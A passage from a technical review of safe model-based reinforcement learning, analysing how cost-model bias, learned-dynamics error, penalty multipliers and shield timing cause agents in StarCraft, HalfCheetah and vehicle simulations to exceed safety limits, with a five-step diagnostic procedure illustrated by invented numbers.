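A useful margin would require a far smaller error. In their version of HalfCheetah, the two-legged running task, two agents control three joints each, and every step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. A cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to about 0.33 per 14 steps. The cost model's bias was at most about 0.004 per step, which takes up 0.05 of that allowance. To keep the margin below 0.33, the transition error would have to be below about 0.0034. The training logs gave an upper estimate of 0.73 for each agent. The actual error may be much smaller, because this estimate compares the model's prediction with a state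 computed after the next observation, and these would differ even if the model were perfect. However, we cannot tell from the logs whether the actual error is below 0.0034.

### How far imagined costs fell short

Because they could not calculate a useful margin, Shmueli and Shperberg measured the gap between imagined and real cost directly, in 3 training runs on the StarCraft map 8m and 15 on HalfCheetah. The model underestimated the real cost in 17 of the 18 runs. In the other run, the real cost was close to zero.

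On 8m, the imagined cost per 14 steps averaged 0.728 and the real cost 1.083, so the model underestimated the cost by about a third. The cost model's bias explains only about 0.004 of the 0.354 difference. The estimated next-step bias has the right sign to explain the rest, but it sums to about 0.8 over 14 steps, more than twice the difference, probably because the estimate also includes costs beyond those steps. The dynamics are therefore the more likely source of the error, but their exact share is unknown.

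The evidence from HalfCheetah is weaker. With the learned multiplier and a limit of 25, the model missed 35% of the real cost on average, but the three runs varied widely, at 68%, 23% and 4%. The two estimated biases add up to 0.002, a tenth of the 0.020 gap, so the split does not explain where the error came from.

The measurement also spreads each episode's cost evenly over its steps, although StarCraft losses often come in bursts. A small average bias does not show that the cost model detects the steps on which a unit dies, and Shmueli and Shperberg have not measured its recall on these steps.

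### Changing the price of cost

To separate the multiplier's effect from the world model's, Shmueli and Shperberg trained the same system with different multipliers. In the 8m task, eight Marines (infantry units) fight eight enemy Marines. The cost is the number of Marines lost, and if the battle ends with enemies still alive, the survivors usually count too. CA-MAMBA puts predicted reward and cost on a common scale before applying the multiplier, so a multiplier of 1 gives them equal weight. The table shows results for 8m after 100,000 interactions with a cost limit of zero, and for HalfCheetah after a million interactions with a cost limit of 5. The researchers trained the equal-weight version on HalfCheetah in two separate sets of three runs.

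| Price of cost | 8m: cost | 8m: battles won | HalfCheetah: cost | HalfCheetah: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 63% | 474 | 2,683 |
| Learned from imagined cost | 2.49 | 95% | 29.1 | 1,971 |
| Learned from real cost | 2.05 | 95% | 18.2 | 1,974 |
| Equal weight | 1.75 | 97% | 0.6 and 2.4 | 1,954 and 1,985 |
| Five times equal weight | 8.00 | 0% | | |

Giving cost equal weight reduced it by two thirds on 8m compared with giving it no weight, so the cost predictions must contain useful information about which actions are dangerous. A model that underestimated cost by about a third could still guide learning. Halving every predicted cost would make no difference, as with SPOWL's planner, though here the reason is that the common scale cancels the change. It would not cancel an error that varies between situations.

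On HalfCheetah, the multiplier largely caused the missed limit. With the learned multiplier, the average cost was 3.6 times the limit, while all six runs that weighted cost and reward equally stayed within it and earned about the same reward. The learned multiplier starts near zero and rises too slowly. Each episode raises it by 0.00004 for every unit of cost above the limit. If every episode exceeded the limit by 25, the multiplier would need 1,000 episodes to reach equal weight, which is the entire training run. When Shmueli and Shperberg started it at equal weight, two of three runs met the limit.

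There is less evidence against the multiplier on 8m. The learned multiplier achieved more than nine tenths of the reduction from 5.28 to 1.75, and the remaining difference is within the spread between runs. No multiplier setting met the limit of zero. One of the methods without a world model reached 0.90 on this map after 50 times as many interactions, so lower values are possible, but the experiment does not show whether CA-MAMBA would need more training or a better model to reach them. Each experiment covers only one task, with three runs per setting.

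Setting the multiplier from imagined cost, as SafeDreamer does when it trains its policy in imagination, lets the model's error affect the multiplier too. On 8m, the multiplier set this way reached only 0.22, compared with 0.54 when CA-MAMBA used real cost. The difference in the resulting cost could be due to chance, but we would expect a lower multiplier from a model that underestimates cost.

Weighting cost too heavily can look like a failure to learn. At five times equal weight, the agents avoided combat until time ran out, so all eight Marines survived but still counted as cost. A team that loses every Marine also has a cost of 8 and no wins. The two results look identical in the table, although the first team needs a lower weight on cost and the second needs to learn to fight.

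A weight on predicted cost that keeps rising while the real cost stays the same also suggests that the cost model is failing to predict the hazard. Shmueli and Shperberg describe an agent that chooses between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1. The cost model predicts zero cost for both, so the agent always chooses the unsafe action. Each violation raises the weight, but the agent's choice doesn't change because the predicted cost is still zero. On 8m, the weight also kept rising, but the cost fell.

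A penalty weight that depends on real cost also reacts only after violations occur. When CA-MAMBA trained a four-legged robot, cost first appeared after about 400,000 interactions, while the weight was still zero. By 800,000 interactions, the average cost had reached 83, more than three times the limit of 25, and it fell to 17 by the end. Over the same number of interactions, one method without a world model had almost no cost above the limit, though it had barely learned to walk. CA-MAMBA therefore needs fewer interactions to learn a good policy, but those interactions are not necessarily safer.

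### Replacing the learned dynamics

A more direct test replaces the learned dynamics with the true ones and leaves everything else unchanged. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) did this in *V-OCBF* with a shield for a simulated vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. They used recorded drives to train a barrier function, which gives each state a number that is positive if the vehicle can stay safe from there. The shield considers only actions that do not reduce this number too quickly, and picks the one closest to the proposed action. It needs a dynamics model to predict how an action would change the number.

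| How the barrier was trained | Dynamics the shield uses | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| From recorded steps | True | 0.48% |
| From recorded steps | Learned | 1.72% |
| Through the learned dynamics | Learned | 5.36% |

Without a shield, the vehicle's policy was unsafe in about half of all episodes, so even the worst of these shields prevented most accidents. Tayal and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the shield copes well with moderate errors in the dynamics. But the learned dynamics led to more than three times as many unsafe episodes, about nine in 500 instead of two or three. Both rows use the same barrier, so apart from chance, this difference comes from the dynamics. A better dynamics model could lower the 1.72% unsafe rate by at most 1.24 percentage points.

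Using the learned dynamics during training as well made the result worse. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to training that relies on predictions for actions the recordings do not contain. But the training method also differs, because the barrier in the first two rows learns only from recorded actions. Without a barrier trained in the same way on the true dynamics, we cannot tell how much of the additional 3.64 points comes from model error.

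### Checking parts against known physics

Some errors can be detected without any accidents because the prediction contradicts known physics. The robot's shin has a fixed length, so a model that predicts a knee and an ankle too far apart must be wrong. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses such relationships to find faults in simulators. The method checks which relationship the simulator violates, then estimates which incorrect physical constant would explain the violation, such as a link mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0.

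Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael introduced 15 faults into a simulator. Without measurement noise, their method identified the violated relationship in all 15 cases, and it found the wrong constant in all seven cases caused by a single constant. Directly comparing the outputs of the faulty and correct simulators also detected every fault but did not locate it. A standard statistical test located the faults almost as well as their method when it was given the error for each relationship separately. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking each relationship separately rather than from the method's advanced algebra.

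They also compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven simulated environments and found no changes in the dynamics. They did find that Reacher, a simulated robot arm, calculates part of its observation from outdated positions. A world model trained on these observations could appear to have the wrong dynamics even though the fault is in the observations.

A model can pass such physical checks, for example by keeping the shin at the right length, and still estimate a hazard inaccurately because it is wrong about how slippery the floor is. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained a model to respect the physical relationships, it violated them less but was no better at long predictions. Conversely, a faulty part may do little harm. In another test, they rewarded agents for approaching a target energy, and the agents learned about as well when the masses in the energy formula were wrong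 by up to 100% as when they were correct.

### Finding out why a shield was late

A shield can intervene too late even if all its estimates are correct. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses two simulated tasks where this would be fatal, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone. In both tasks, some states lead to failure whatever the agent does next, and doing nothing also ends in failure. The agent first learns a safety policy. It then learns a second policy for reaching different goals, and a switching rule decides at each step which policy acts. The risk estimates come from networks that predict long-term outcomes directly, without a world model.

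In their algorithm, the safety policy takes over when the estimated danger of its own next action exceeds a threshold, and the exploring policy resumes when the estimated danger of its action falls below a second threshold. While the exploring policy is in control, the rule therefore checks whether the agent can recover now, but not whether it could still recover after one more exploratory step. If a single step can use up the remaining safety margin, the switch will come too late unless the threshold allows for this.

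An estimation error can also delay the switch. One way to measure danger is to count the steps the agent needs to return to a safe region. This number is infinite beyond the point of no return, but a neural network's output changes gradually. The network may therefore predict a moderate number of steps for a state from which the agent cannot recover, and the agent keeps exploring. For this reason, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues add a second estimate, based on how close the agent will come to failure.

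Researchers can tell these causes apart by logging the estimated danger, the threshold and the acting policy at every step. If the estimate was still below the threshold when the last chance to recover passed, either the estimate was too low or the threshold was too high. If the estimate was above the threshold but the exploring policy still acted, the switching mechanism failed. If the safety policy took over in time and the agent failed anyway, the problem was the safety policy or the execution of its actions. Wang and colleagues also distinguish detecting a danger from recovering from it.

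### A diagnosis in five steps

A tester can combine these tests into one procedure, shown here with the simulated robot that falls in 6% of 1,000 crossings despite a limit of 2%. All numbers are invented. The planner scores each route by its reward minus the penalty weight times the predicted risk, so the tester can change the weight without retraining anything.

1. Compare predicted and observed hazards under the policy that actually acted, including the shield's interventions. The model predicted an average risk of 2%, and the robot fell in 6% of crossings. The standard error is about 0.75 percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference. The tester should also check randomly chosen routes. If the estimates are accurate there but too low for the routes the planner picks, the planner is exploiting the model's errors.

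2. Test the cost model on real states. Given the recorded positions, it recognises 57 of the 60 falls and raises one false alarm, so it would put the hazard frequency at 5.8%. Its bias therefore explains only 0.2 of the 4-point gap. By Shmueli and Shperberg's formula, the other 3.8 points come from the dynamics, provided that the model started from the correct state. The tester checks this by starting it from the simulator's true state, and the prediction rises only from 2% to 2.1%.

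3. Replace the learned dynamics with the simulator and leave the cost model, planner, price and shield as they are. The robot now falls in 3.5% of crossings. A better dynamics model would help, but even a perfect one would not meet the limit. Letting the planner consider ten times as many routes makes no further difference, so its search is probably not the problem.

4. Vary the price, with both the learned and the true dynamics. The table shows how often the robot falls in 1,000 crossings with each combination.

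| | Present price | Doubled price |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| True dynamics | 3.5% | 1.5% |

5. Check the timing of the remaining falls. There are 15 of them when the dynamics are correct and the price is doubled. For each one, the tester restarts the simulator from earlier and earlier moments and lets the backup policy take over. The latest moment from which it prevents the fall in at least 19 of 20 restarts is the deadline. Suppose the alarm came after the deadline in nine cases, before it in two, and not at all in four. An earlier alarm might then have prevented nine falls, while a better backup policy or more precise motors might have prevented two. In the other four, the shield missed the danger completely.

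Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the dynamics are at fault because they produce the earliest wrong output. But the robot stays above its limit if we only correct the dynamics or only double the penalty. We also cannot give each fault a fixed share of the blame, because the table shows that correcting the dynamics prevents 25 falls per 1,000 crossings at the present penalty but only 15 at the doubled penalty.

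Checking in this order saves work. If the model had predicted 6% in the first step, and its separate predictions for wet and dry floors had also been right, the tester could have moved on to the penalty and the shield. But a low average prediction error is not enough reason to skip checking the model. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which more accurate one-step predictions did not necessarily come with better control.

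### When the procedure fails

Every comparison needs more data when hazards are rare. If all the hazard frequencies in the example were a hundred times lower, the tester would need about 100,000 crossings per version instead of 1,000. With only three recorded falls, the cost model could recognise all of them and still have a recall below 50%, since even a model with 50% recall would recognise all three one time in eight.

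Without a simulator, testers cannot replace the dynamics or restart the robot just before a fall. They can still test the cost model on recorded states, compare predictions with outcomes, and check whether alarms and motor commands came on time. They could also vary the penalty for danger, but lowering it would expose a real robot to more falls. These tests can rule out some explanations, but several often remain.

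Combined faults can mislead even a tester who has a simulator. If the cost model assigns no cost to falling down the stairwell, replacing the learned dynamics may change nothing, because the planner will not avoid the fall even when it is predicted accurately. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the learned dynamics were accurate. Testing repairs in combination, as in the table above, avoids this mistake, but five parts, each repaired or left alone, give 32 combinations.

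Finally, replacing one part can change the data that the other parts learn from. In the StarCraft experiments, each penalty led to different behaviour, so each world model trained on different battles. On 8m, the upper estimate of the transition error was 0.66 per agent with no penalty and 0.52 at equal weight. The drop in cost from 5.28 to 1.75 therefore reflects the penalty's effect on the whole learning loop, and part of it may come from a more accurate model. To isolate the penalty's effect, the tester would have to keep the log and the world model fixed, but the result might no longer hold once the robot started learning from its own new crossings.
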